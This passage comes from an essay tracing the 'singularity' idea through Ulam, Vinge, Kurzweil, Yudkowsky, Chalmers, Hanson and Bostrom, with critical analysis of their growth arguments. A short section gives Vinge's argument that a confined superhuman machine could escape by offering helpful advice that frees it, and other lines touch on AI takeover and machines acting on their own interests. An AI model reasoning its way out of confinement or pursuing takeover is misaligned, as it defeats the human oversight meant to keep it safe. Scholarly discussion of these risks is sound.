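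Ulam also liked to use technical terms playfully. A page earlier he describes von Neumann walking "with considerable random acceleration, but never with great speed". Just after the singularity sentence, he recalls that von Neumann made ironic comments on history "with a mathematician's formulation", some of which only mathematicians could appreciate. Either man could easily have come up with "essential singularity" in the same playful way. But Ulam was writing for the American Mathematical Society, whose members would know the term, and "singularity" alone would have been enough for a vague comparison. He may have chosen "essential" because it sounds more drastic, or because it also ordinarily means "fundamental". The phrase is probably a figure of speech, though it could still make a serious point.

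The verb is cautious too. Technology "gives the appearance of approaching" a singularity, which is a weaker claim than that it is approaching one, and much weaker than that it will reach one. Ulam's wording allows for the appearance to be misleading. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another starts at 1 and grows in almost the same way at first but levels off at 1,000. After five years they stand at 32 and about 31, and hardly anyone could tell them apart. After ten years they stand at 1,024 and about 506. In the fifth year both would appear to be growing without limit, but people who concluded that they were would be wrong about the second.

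The most direct reading of the sentence is that human life as people know it would end, and this reading also has the best support. It needs no mathematics, and it agrees with what Ulam reports on page 39 about nuclear energy. The words "as we know them" leave open whether human affairs would stop altogether or continue in some unfamiliar form. Von Neumann's fear of a calamity after the war and the title of his essay both make a complete stop plausible. But in the remark that Ulam quotes just before the sentence, von Neumann expects "entirely different things" to occupy the human mind, so he at least sometimes imagined a future that still had people in it.

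## How Vinge and Kurzweil used the word singularity

Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge* (2012), an interview for *Wired*, he recalled saying there that human-level AI would shake the world, but that whatever followed superhuman AI would be "fundamentally unintelligible". He believed he had thought of the comparison with a black hole while he was talking.

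Vinge published the idea in January 1983, in a short opinion piece for *Omni*. The entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces the main passage. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as hard to see through as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He thought science fiction writers had already run into this problem, because anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world simple enough to understand.

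A black hole has a singularity at its center and is surrounded by an event horizon, a boundary from inside which not even light can escape. The Long Now Foundation quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as writing that at the singularity "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down". In *Omni*, Vinge compared history to the center of a black hole. In 2012 he explained the comparison by saying that outsiders can learn only a few things about a black hole, which in general relativity are its mass, electric charge and spin. That explanation is about the horizon rather than the center, and Yudkowsky called Vinge's version of the idea the "Event Horizon".

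Vinge was a mathematician, but he took the image of a singularity from physics rather than complex analysis. When Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*, described a singularity to him as the point at which a function goes infinite, Vinge replied instead that he used the word because things were "completely unknowable beyond that point".

### Why prediction would fail

People have always been bad at foreseeing what inventions will do, so Vinge had to explain why the singularity was different. People could understand the unexpected consequences of earlier inventions afterward. Vinge argued that someone could explain the twenty-first century to a time-traveling Mark Twain in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish, and that humans trying to understand the world after the singularity would be like the goldfish.

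The argument depends on forecasters' usual assumption that people in the future will have much the same motives and intelligence as people today. Someone in 1900 could not have known about penicillin or jet engines, but could safely assume that the people of 1950 would want money and status and be about as clever as the people of 1900. Forecasters would lose that assumption as well if minds as far above people as people are above goldfish made the important decisions.

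Yudkowsky (2007) illustrated the claim with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A person would have to play as well as Deep Blue to predict each of its moves, but even a beginner can predict that it will win, because the beginner knows what it is trying to do. Greater intelligence therefore makes the steps harder to predict than the result. Vinge can conclude that the result is unpredictable too only if people also don't know, or can't understand, what the superhuman minds want.

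Vinge did not treat the barrier as absolute. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he guessed that superhuman minds would exchange information much faster than speech allows and might copy and merge parts of themselves. He also liked to repeat the objection of a friend in robotics, who said the future would not be unintelligible to anyone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", as the friend himself intended to do. Vinge agreed that people who raised their own intelligence might understand what was happening. The black hole analogy fits this point well, because an astronaut falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special when crossing the horizon.

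### The routes in the 1993 essay

Good had thought mainly about a machine that people would build. In the essay, which he wrote for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, could "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
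- The connection between people and computers could become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists could find ways to improve the human brain.

In 2012 Vinge added a fifth route, a "Digital Gaia" made up of the networked microprocessors in everyday objects, and called it the most alien of the five. He took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, since only one has to work. But he wrote that the first three depended largely on better computer hardware, so they could all fail for the same reason.

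Vinge called using computers to improve human minds "intelligence amplification". He thought it was probably an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building a mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He had hoped it would also be safer, but was no longer sure. He thought it might create "a rather sinister elite", and that a mind designed from scratch might be kinder than a human one shaped by millions of years of deadly competition.

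Vinge based his prediction on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising results within thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. As of late 2026, four years of that period remain.

Vinge also described what would happen if the singularity never came. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design of more complex chips, and no machine would wake up. This could happen if each neuron did far more computing than most researchers believed. A minority at a 1992 workshop suspected that it did, which meant the computers of the time might have been ten billion times too weak to match a brain. But Vinge thought that if the singularity was possible, it would happen even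 if every government feared it, because automation gave such an advantage in business, war and even art that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else developed it first.

Vinge expected something close to Good's intelligence explosion to follow. Natural selection tests an idea by letting animals live or die. People can test ideas in their heads thousands of times faster, and Vinge thought that machines would be much faster still. He saw no reason why the resulting progress should not include creating even more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale". Like Good, Vinge did not say how long each round of improvement would take, but he added the assumption that each would be shorter than the last.

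Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly superhuman" mind is a human mind running faster. A strongly superhuman mind is better in ways that speed alone can't provide, just as a dog's mind probably wouldn't reach human insights even after a thousand years of thought. Only a strongly superhuman mind fully supports the claim that the future is unknowable, because a very fast human mind would still have human motives.

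Vinge's argument about control required only the weak kind. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines and examining their results safely, which Vinge described as Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution". Vinge thought confinement would fail. A machine that thinks a million times faster than its guards would have more than 2,700 years of thinking time for each of their days, and sooner or later it could come up with helpful advice that would also set it free.

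### Ulam and Good in the same essay

Vinge first defines the singularity by superhuman intelligence and only then quotes Ulam and Good. He says that von Neumann, as reported by Ulam, saw it early in the 1950s and that Good did in the 1960s, and he explains what each of them missed.

Vinge credited von Neumann with the word, as reported by Ulam. But he thought von Neumann seemed to have "normal progress" in mind, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without superhumanity, he expected people to end up with more technical riches than they could properly absorb, an idea he took from the biologist Gunther Stent, who had predicted an end to progress. On Vinge's view, then, accelerating technology of the kind Ulam described would not lead to a singularity by itself and might lead to a standstill.

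Vinge gave von Neumann more credit in 2001, when he told the magazine *Locus* that von Neumann had expected technology to become so advanced that the situation would be "unknowable", an idea much like Vinge's own. Ulam's sentence does not go that far, and Vinge seems to have read his own meaning into it.

Vinge credits Good with "the essence of the runaway" but says that Good did not pursue its most disturbing consequences. He writes that a machine like the one Good described would no more be a tool of people than people are tools of rabbits. The criticism is fair to the 1965 paper, in which Good made docility a condition without discussing it further, but less fair to Good himself, who had written about extermination in 1959 and a takeover in 1970, in papers that Vinge does not cite.

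The comparison with rabbits is incomplete because rabbits did not design people, while the builders of the first superhuman machine would have some influence over its goals. Vinge admits this later in the essay. He writes that people are the initiators and can set the starting conditions, but he compares this to starting an avalanche, where it may not be clear which nudge is the right one.

Vinge also credited Good with a "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He had heard of it in the 1960s but could not find where Good had written it, and asked readers for help. Under this rule, a machine that expected to meet a superior would have a reason to treat people well. Vinge called the idea wonderful but said most of his friends did not believe it, because it is so hard to say what the machine would gain.

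### Whether Vinge knew Ulam's sentence in 1982

Vinge probably did not know Ulam's sentence when he first used the word. He told *Locus* that NASA had asked him for a talk in 1992 or 1993 and that he had "tried to look at precursors" for the essay. He then mentioned the obituary. In 2003 he told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that he had "discovered" Good's paper, which also sounds as if he found it after forming his own view. In his story about the panel, he explains the word only in terms of black holes, and he had been writing fiction about superhuman intelligence since the 1960s without using the word.

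All of this comes from Vinge's memory, years after the events. He did not say in any of these interviews when he first read the obituary. The American Mathematical Society had published it in its *Bulletin*, where a mathematician could easily have seen it and forgotten it. But his explanation of the word is consistent and does not depend on Ulam.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil uses the same word but starts from the history of technology as a whole. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he claimed that any evolutionary process speeds up because each stage provides the tools for the next. Cells took billions of years to appear. Once DNA could record the results of evolution's experiments, new body plans came in tens of millions of years. People then made tools and used them to make better tools, which moved the process from biology to technology. Engineers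 now use computers to design faster computers. Success also attracts money, which increases the rate of growth.

Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. He took 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and worked out how many calculations per second each delivered for $1,000. By his figures, the speed for that price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. Moore's law, which concerns the number of transistors on a chip, covers only the last part of this period. Before integrated circuits there were electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and each time one technology reached its limits, another replaced it.

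Computer prices and speeds can be measured, so this part of the case depends little on judgment. But Kurzweil applied the law to technology in general. He estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every ten years, so the twenty-first century would produce roughly 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate in the year 2000. The figure follows if progress runs at twice that rate in the first decade, four times in the second, and so on up to 1,024 times in the tenth, which adds up to 20,460 years. The doubling itself is hard to check because there is no agreed unit of progress.

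### How he arrived at 2045

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, based his date for the singularity on computing power. He expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and the world to spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. At that price, a year's new computers would perform at least 10²⁶ calculations per second. He estimated 10¹⁶ for one human brain, so the new computers would at least match the brains of ten billion people combined.

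Kurzweil did not call this the singularity, because it would not yet expand human intelligence enough. He expected that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and that a year's new computers would together provide 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He considered that change profound enough to set the date of the singularity at 2045.

Kurzweil chose the threshold of a billion, and with a threshold of a thousand, the same figures would put the singularity in the late 2030s. His figures also require very fast growth, since going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes about thirty doublings, or one every six months for fifteen years. He put the doubling time in 2005 at about a year, so the growth rate would have to keep rising. But growth this fast makes the date less sensitive to his estimate of the brain's computing power. If a brain needed a thousand times as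 much computing as he thought, ten more doublings would make up the difference in five years.

Kurzweil acknowledged that computing power is not the same as intelligence. He expected researchers to scan the brain in ever finer detail, work out how its regions operate and have good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, thought this was much too optimistic. In *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, the research group AI Impacts summarizes his argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that a detailed scientific understanding of the brain is unlikely by 2045. Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book. Developers have since made most of their progress by training large networks on text, without the detailed knowledge of the brain that the two men disagreed about.

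Kurzweil kept the date in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay on his ideas, reports his forecast that AI will match people at every human ability by 2029. He says that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI.

The essay traces the name "singularity" to a mathematical function that approaches infinity. Kurzweil had explained the word that way himself, although he always said his own growth rates stay finite. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) chose the comparison to an event horizon instead. He wrote that infinity was not relevant, that the singularity was not a discrete event, and that seeing past it was difficult but not impossible.

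### Why Ulam's sentence suits Kurzweil better than Good's

Near the start of his 2005 book, Kurzweil quotes Ulam's sentence, attributes it to von Neumann, and finds two ideas in it, "acceleration and singularity". He takes the first to mean that human progress is exponential and the second to mean that exponential growth starts slowly and then becomes explosive. Ulam's "ever accelerating" is vaguer than "exponential", but his sentence still matches the main points of Kurzweil's theory. It is about technology in general and changes in the way people live. Kurzweil also expected new technology to change work, the body and even death, and he considered nanotechnology and biotechnology important along with AI.

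Good's argument fits Kurzweil's view less well than Ulam's sentence does, because in Good's explosion machines do the designing and "the intelligence of man" falls far behind. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines, so that most of the intelligence of human civilization would be nonbiological but the civilization would "remain human". Ulam's words "as we know them" allow for this.

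Kurzweil did use Good's loop, and he printed Good's passage in the book, though without the docility proviso. Critics had objected that progress could not go on accelerating, because people would eventually be unable to think fast enough to keep up. Kurzweil answered that machines which improve their own designs would take over at that point and "enable the trend to continue". Good, by contrast, had expected such machines to cause a sudden break with everything before them.

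Kurzweil thought that smooth trends let him forecast decades ahead, a view that is hard to reconcile with von Neumann's doubts in 1955 about foreseeing the effects of technology.

### Milestones and S-curves

Kurzweil charted important events, such as the first cells, the first tools and the computer, to show that the acceleration goes back to the beginning of life. He plotted how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. With both axes logarithmic, the points fell close to a straight line, because the gaps shortened toward the present. Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asked whether such trends predict anything, or whether people were drawing a line through arbitrarily chosen points.

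Kurzweil replied by combining fifteen lists of events chosen by others, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The result was a thicker line with the same slope. The physicist Theodore Modis then grouped the events into 28 clusters, which also fell along the line.

This answers the charge that Kurzweil picked events to suit his theory, but all fifteen lists may still share a bias, because people know more about recent events and divide them more finely. If an author picks one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from 10 million and so on, each gap is nine-tenths of the earlier event's age, and the chart shows a straight line whatever the events were. A medieval author who chose events this way would have drawn the same line, ending in the Middle Ages.

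Kurzweil has a better answer in cases that don't depend on a list. The World Wide Web, for example, took only about ten years to go from its invention to use by a quarter of the population in advanced countries. Few people would deny that technology changes faster now than it did 50,000 years ago, but the milestones don't provide a rate that anyone could project into the future. Kurzweil came close to agreeing in 2006. After Kelly cited an extension of the chart by the blogger Kevin Drum, Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" and said the only point of these charts was that acceleration had taken place.

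The other main criticism is that exponential growth does not last. Rabbits in a new country, for example, multiply until they run short of food, so their numbers follow an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then flattens out. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that every exponential is really an S-curve or something similar, and added that Kurzweil knew this.

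Kurzweil argued that each technology follows an S-curve, but that a new one takes over when the old one flattens. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow it. He argued that innovation, unlike a rabbit population, produces many of the resources it needs to grow, because each generation of tools helps to make the next. He thought the physical limits of matter and energy would not constrain this growth for another century or two.

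The history of computing partly supports Kurzweil, since one technology had already taken over from another four times. But a series of S-curves is exponential only if each new technology arrives in time and adds about as many doublings as the last. If the first brings ten doublings and each later one brings half as many as the one before, the total will never exceed twenty. The four past handovers are a reason to expect a fifth, but not to expect dozens more on schedule.

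Vinge trusted such curves less, although he had used one for his own date. In 2012 he called Moore's law an observation about the past that people had turned into an extrapolation about the future. He said some mathematical models are so attractive that people keep using them even when they know the models do not work.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

By 2007 people were using "singularity" in so many senses that Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools. He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim that goes much further.

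| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the past suggests | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than people will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about that future | Vinge |
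| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | The process runs away until it reaches physical limits | Good and Yudkowsky himself |

Yudkowsky wrote that the three schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example was someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. An event horizon would make such predictions impossible, because the forecaster would have to outguess a superhuman mind, and they would be wrong if there were an intelligence explosion, because progress would speed up once machines were doing the research. The event horizon and intelligence explosion schools also conflict with each other, since anyone who says that intelligence will rise to its physical limits is predicting what lies beyond the horizon.

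Yudkowsky called Vinge's meaning the original one on the grounds that Vinge had coined the word, but Ulam had used "singularity" for a break in human history 25 years before the *Omni* piece. Ulam does not appear in Yudkowsky's scheme, and his sentence only partly fits it. His phrase "ever accelerating" belongs to the first school, but he did not claim that the curve was smooth enough for forecasts or mention superhuman minds.

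Vinge does not fit neatly either, because his 1993 essay draws on all three schools. He used a hardware trend to estimate when superhuman intelligence would arrive, described a runaway increase in intelligence, and then said that nobody could predict what would follow. These claims are consistent because he used the trend only to predict when superhuman intelligence would arrive, not what it would do.

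Kurzweil's position is harder to make consistent, because he extended his curves past the horizon. He expected machines to match people by 2029 and the singularity to come in 2045. If Good was right, machines that can do everything people can, including designing machines, should not need sixteen years for the next big step. Kurzweil could answer that a few such machines add little to the work of billions of people, and that computing power takes time to build up. But he also imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times as intelligent as today's and thinking a thousand times as fast, for whom one year would be like a millennium. If the rate of progress only doubles every decade, it will be about 23 times as high in 2045 as in 2000. For one year to count as a thousand, progress would have to speed up much more than that, as Good expected.

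## How Yudkowsky, Chalmers and Bostrom restated Good's argument

Between 2010 and 2014, three writers tried to supply the premises that Good had left unstated. Chalmers turned the passage into a numbered argument. Yudkowsky asked how much a mind gains when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the speed of the process as a fraction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). All three kept Good's design loop but did not rely on his theory of the brain.

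### From AI to AI++

Chalmers thought academics had neglected the singularity idea, perhaps because it sounded so speculative. He wanted opponents to see exactly which premise of the argument they would have to deny. He defined AI as a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ as one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

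1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops people or machines from using their abilities.

Chalmers begins with a machine of ordinary human ability, the kind that Bowden had called pointless, so he has to argue for the steps that lead up to Good's starting point. He gives two reasons to expect AI. The brain appears to be a machine, and people will probably learn to copy its workings closely enough to reproduce its behavior. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. This argument depends only on evolution having succeeded,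 while Good's argument from evolution depended on how long each step took. Chalmers admits, though, that evolution may have needed enormous luck. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

Good had guessed that doubling the cost would be enough to get from AI to AI+. Chalmers replaced this guess with the idea of an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to make more intelligent ones. Having children is not extendible, because parents cannot produce a genius by improving how they conceive. Copying a brain is not obviously extendible either, because a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible, because engineers can nearly always improve a program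 or let a learning process run longer.

This answers Bowden better than Good's reply did. Even if a machine of ordinary ability cost far more than a child, its makers would also have a method for building the next one. But a method might be extendible only up to the human level. A machine that learned only by imitating people, for example, might level off near the best of them. Chalmers thought it implausible that the limit would lie just there, but he did not rule it out.

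### The proportionality thesis

The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers uses AI₁ for the first machine that is more intelligent than its creator, and AI₀ for that creator. He then assumes a *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Suppose AI₁ is 10 percent more intelligent than AI₀. The thesis implies that AI₁ can design a machine at least 10 percent more intelligent than any AI₀ could design. Since AI₀ could design AI₁, AI₁ can design an AI₂ at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and every machine after it, so after 49 steps intelligence has risen more than a hundredfold.

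The thesis supplies two assumptions Good took for granted: that a better design is always within the designer's reach, and that the gains do not shrink from one machine to the next. Because the thesis does not cover how long the steps take, Chalmers adds a separate premise that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain, so the later steps should take less time than the first. He treats rising speed and rising intelligence as two different explosions, either of which could happen without the other.

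The thesis need only hold for one kind of system that people can build, over, say, a hundred generations. Some researchers doubt that a single quantity called intelligence exists, but Chalmers shows that the argument can instead use an ability that can be used to increase itself, such as programming, as long as some other ability that people care about rises with it. He thought such a rise more plausible for science than for happiness. Mayne's 1962 doubt about intractable scientific problems is relevant here.

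The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. If three successive machines score 100, 200 and 400, the score doubles each time. On a scale that uses the base-10 logarithms of those scores, the same machines score about 2, 2.3 and 2.6, and the proportionate gains shrink. Chalmers saw this and limited the argument to measures that fit people's intuitions about intelligence. But people have little intuition about what it would mean to be 10 percent more intelligent than von Neumann.

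Chalmers's only positive evidence is a comparison between Turing and an average person. The difference in their design ability was relatively small, he wrote, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed "nothing of importance". The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), objects that this example comes from a single moment very early in computing, when the easy ideas were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so greater intelligence does not always bring greater design ability. It is also not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything themselves.

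These objections are sound, and they leave the thesis with little direct support. Chalmers had called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. If returns did diminish, he argued, a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion. In his 2012 reply to 26 contributions to a symposium on his paper, he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

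### Machines that could but don't

Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine "could" design better machines and that there "would" then be an explosion. But a machine that can do something may not do it, and Chalmers accounts for this with his defeaters. Some are circumstances, such as a war or a shortage of energy or money. Others involve motives, as when people decide not to build AI+ or forbid it, or when AI+ sees that creating a successor is against its own interests.

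Good's selfish machine is a motivational defeater. Chalmers took the problem more seriously than Good had, and thought motives were the most likely thing to prevent an explosion. A single AI+ that greatly valued creating still better machines might be enough to start one, but only if it came first, because other AI+ systems might be able to block a later one.

Chalmers doubted that governments could hold back the technology indefinitely. He discussed the question with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, and they agreed that the American government would not try, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to develop the technology first. Good gave much the same reason in his 1998 note.

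### Returns on cognitive work

In 2013 Yudkowsky turned the proportionality thesis into a question about investment. A mind can put its effort into getting more computing power, faster computers or better ways of thinking, and any of these helps it make further improvements. He asked whether the returns are large enough to keep the process going.

Yudkowsky thought an explosion could start well before ultraintelligence, which he considered sufficient but "very far above what is necessary". In his view, a machine has to be good at improving itself but might be worse than people at most other things. He thought even a program with less general intelligence than a mouse might conceivably make significant improvements to itself, if it was fast and specialized in programming. Such a machine is closer to the "good enough" machine of Good's 1959 paper than to an ultraintelligent one.

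Like Good, Yudkowsky used a chain reaction as an illustration, though he warned that it proved nothing about minds. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942, each neutron produced an average of 1.0006 new ones. The neutron count doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, until the team shut the reactor down. It rose that slowly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons were released late, by the decay of fission products. Without them, the average would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the neutrons released immediately had averaged 1.0006 on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

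The distinction between prompt and delayed neutrons adds the length of a generation, which Good left out. An AI gets a prompt return when it rewrites its own software or rents more computers, and a delayed one when it must wait for a new chip factory. If self-improvement can't continue without new factories, it will proceed at the pace of the chip industry. Yudkowsky expected an AI to look for the fastest investments first. An improvement of a tenth of a percent every hour compounds to a more than 6,000-fold increase over a year.

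He set out three positions, according to how large the returns are.

| Returns | Reason for expecting them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Too small to sustain growth ("fizzle") | The easy discoveries run out, and each further gain takes vastly more computing | Even millions of artificial von Neumanns add little, and life goes on much as before |
| Just enough to sustain growth ("combustion") | Any one AI is tiny beside the world economy | Growth speeds up gradually as AIs take over more of the work |
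| Large and quick ("explosion") | An AI can put its gains back into its own mind, which people have never been able to do | One AI rapidly becomes far more intelligent than people |

Good wrote as if only the last was possible. Yudkowsky also expected it, mainly for the reason in the table. People invented farming, science and computers with essentially the same brains, and none of these inventions let them enlarge those brains, speed up their neurons or rewire them. An AI's growth should therefore rise well above the human curve.

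### What Yudkowsky took from human evolution

Yudkowsky argued that the history of human ancestors does not show that improving a mind becomes rapidly harder as the mind gets better. By his figures, the step from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took about 1.8 million. He admitted that these are just three names on the fossil record and that nobody can measure how much cleverer each species was than the last. Still, the later step did not take ten times as long as the earlier one.

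Yudkowsky's more original argument is about energy. The brain uses roughly 20 percent of the body's supply. If a mutation let it do the same work on 19 percent, and more thinking brought little benefit, the brain would evolve to be smaller and use less energy. Human ancestors' brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better wiring must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. Yudkowsky stressed that this is evidence about the benefits of a larger brain, and does not show how much intelligence a given increase in size produces.

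A third argument comes from the mathematics of natural selection. In a population of size *N*, a mutation that raises an animal's expected number of offspring by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to every member, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. A mutation with a 3 percent advantage in a population of 500,000 therefore has about a 6 percent chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations. If the benefit of each improvement to the brain had dwindled to almost nothing, evolution would practically have stopped, which it evidently did not.

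Yudkowsky then considered how a mind that redesigns itself would handle the same difficulties. Natural selection is blind, and it acted on the brain from outside with roughly constant pressure. A mind that redesigns itself applies more pressure as it improves. If constant pressure produced steady gains, increasing pressure should produce accelerating ones. He concluded that a self-improving machine would either get stuck without outside help or start growing rapidly, with only a narrow range in between.

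Yudkowsky pointed out several gaps in the evidence. Natural selection favors traits that produce more offspring, which great insight may not do; von Neumann, for example, had only one child. If early humans competed to mate with whoever seemed cleverest, a slight mental advantage could have brought far more offspring than its practical use would explain. Selection may also have focused increasingly on the brain, in which case steady gains took ever more selection pressure. He answered that the mathematics still sets a minimum benefit for each mutation, but more offspring does not necessarily mean greater design ability.

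Another problem is that the fossil record stops at the human level. It suggests that returns had not collapsed by then, but it can't show whether they collapse soon afterward. Yudkowsky's evidence about higher levels was how badly the brain performs by the standards of machines. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. This is good evidence against Good's ceiling because it shows that there is room for improvement above the human level, but it doesn't show how much work that improvement would take.

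Yudkowsky also avoided Good's assumption that what took evolution longest would be hardest for engineers. He claimed only that whatever evolution achieved should be easier for engineers, who can picture a finished design and work toward it. Evolution has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, because a half-finished wheel is useless. He called the chimpanzee's brain the cake and the human additions the icing. He granted that engineers might need eighty years to reach the level of *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*, but said this would astonish him.

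### Hanson and the whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson roughly holds the middle position in Yudkowsky's table. The two debated in late 2008, and their debate circulates as a book. Hanson saw history as long periods of steady growth separated by a few sudden increases in the growth rate, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He expected another increase, after which the world economy might double every week to a month. He pictured an economy of brain emulations, which companies could copy as soon as they had the hardware.

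Hanson therefore agreed that growth could become extremely fast but disagreed about where it would happen. In his view, no AI contributes more than a tiny part of the progress in AI, and other projects soon buy or copy whatever one project discovers. Knowledge already spreads this way between nations, so the country with the most knowledge does not leave the others behind. When Yudkowsky wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia's by about 3 percent, because China could import what richer countries already knew.

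The objection also exposes a weakness in Chalmers's induction. He compares AI₁ with "its creator", but thousands of researchers would create it, with all their tools and libraries. A machine could be more intelligent than each of them and still design more slowly than all of them together. Running many copies of the machine would help, but then the amount of computing matters as well as the intelligence of the design.

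Yudkowsky replied that Hanson's growth rates all came from a world in which brains did not change, so they might not hold once brains did. He compared this to the 1970s, when the Federal Reserve tried to exploit a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, and the trade-off shifted as people changed their expectations. He also thought that copying minds was the least valuable way to use computing power. He expected faster, larger or better-designed minds to do more, arguing that no number of chimpanzees can do the work of one scientist.

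He argued that the gains might not spread. Human ancestors pulled far ahead of chimpanzees because genes do not pass between the two species. AI projects might be in a similar position if their systems differed too much to exchange improvements, or if the leaders kept their methods secret. A seven-day lead could then become decisive. If AIs were similar and traded freely, Hanson would be right.

Yudkowsky's reply gives good reason to distrust Hanson's doubling times but no numbers to replace them, and he admitted that his own predictions were only qualitative. Hanson, who read a draft, answered that people can leave a factor out of a model without thinking it negligible. Their dispute matters a great deal for who would control the result but less for Good's conclusion, because an economy full of machines that improve one another could also leave human intelligence far behind.

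### Bostrom's fraction

Bostrom separated the effort that goes into a system from the difficulty of improving it:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. *Recalcitrance* is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. If optimization power doubles while recalcitrance triples, intelligence grows two-thirds as fast as before.

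The formula helps clarify what Good's argument covers, but it is true almost by definition, so it cannot show that an explosion will happen. Good's sentence is entirely about the increase in optimization power that comes from a cleverer designer. He said nothing about recalcitrance, which could rise faster than optimization power.

Bostrom also named three possible speeds for what Good had called a "very short transition period". A slow takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. In these terms, Good's 1959 advice was to aim for a slower takeoff. According to Thorstad, Bostrom considered a fast or moderate takeoff highly likely.

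Once the machine does most of the work of improving itself, optimization power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. For intelligence to become infinite in a finite time, Bostrom also has to assume that recalcitrance falls as the machine improves. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting value after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. He supported the assumption with Moore's law. If roughly constant effort had doubled computing capacity every 18 months, each further unit of capacity must have become easier to add.

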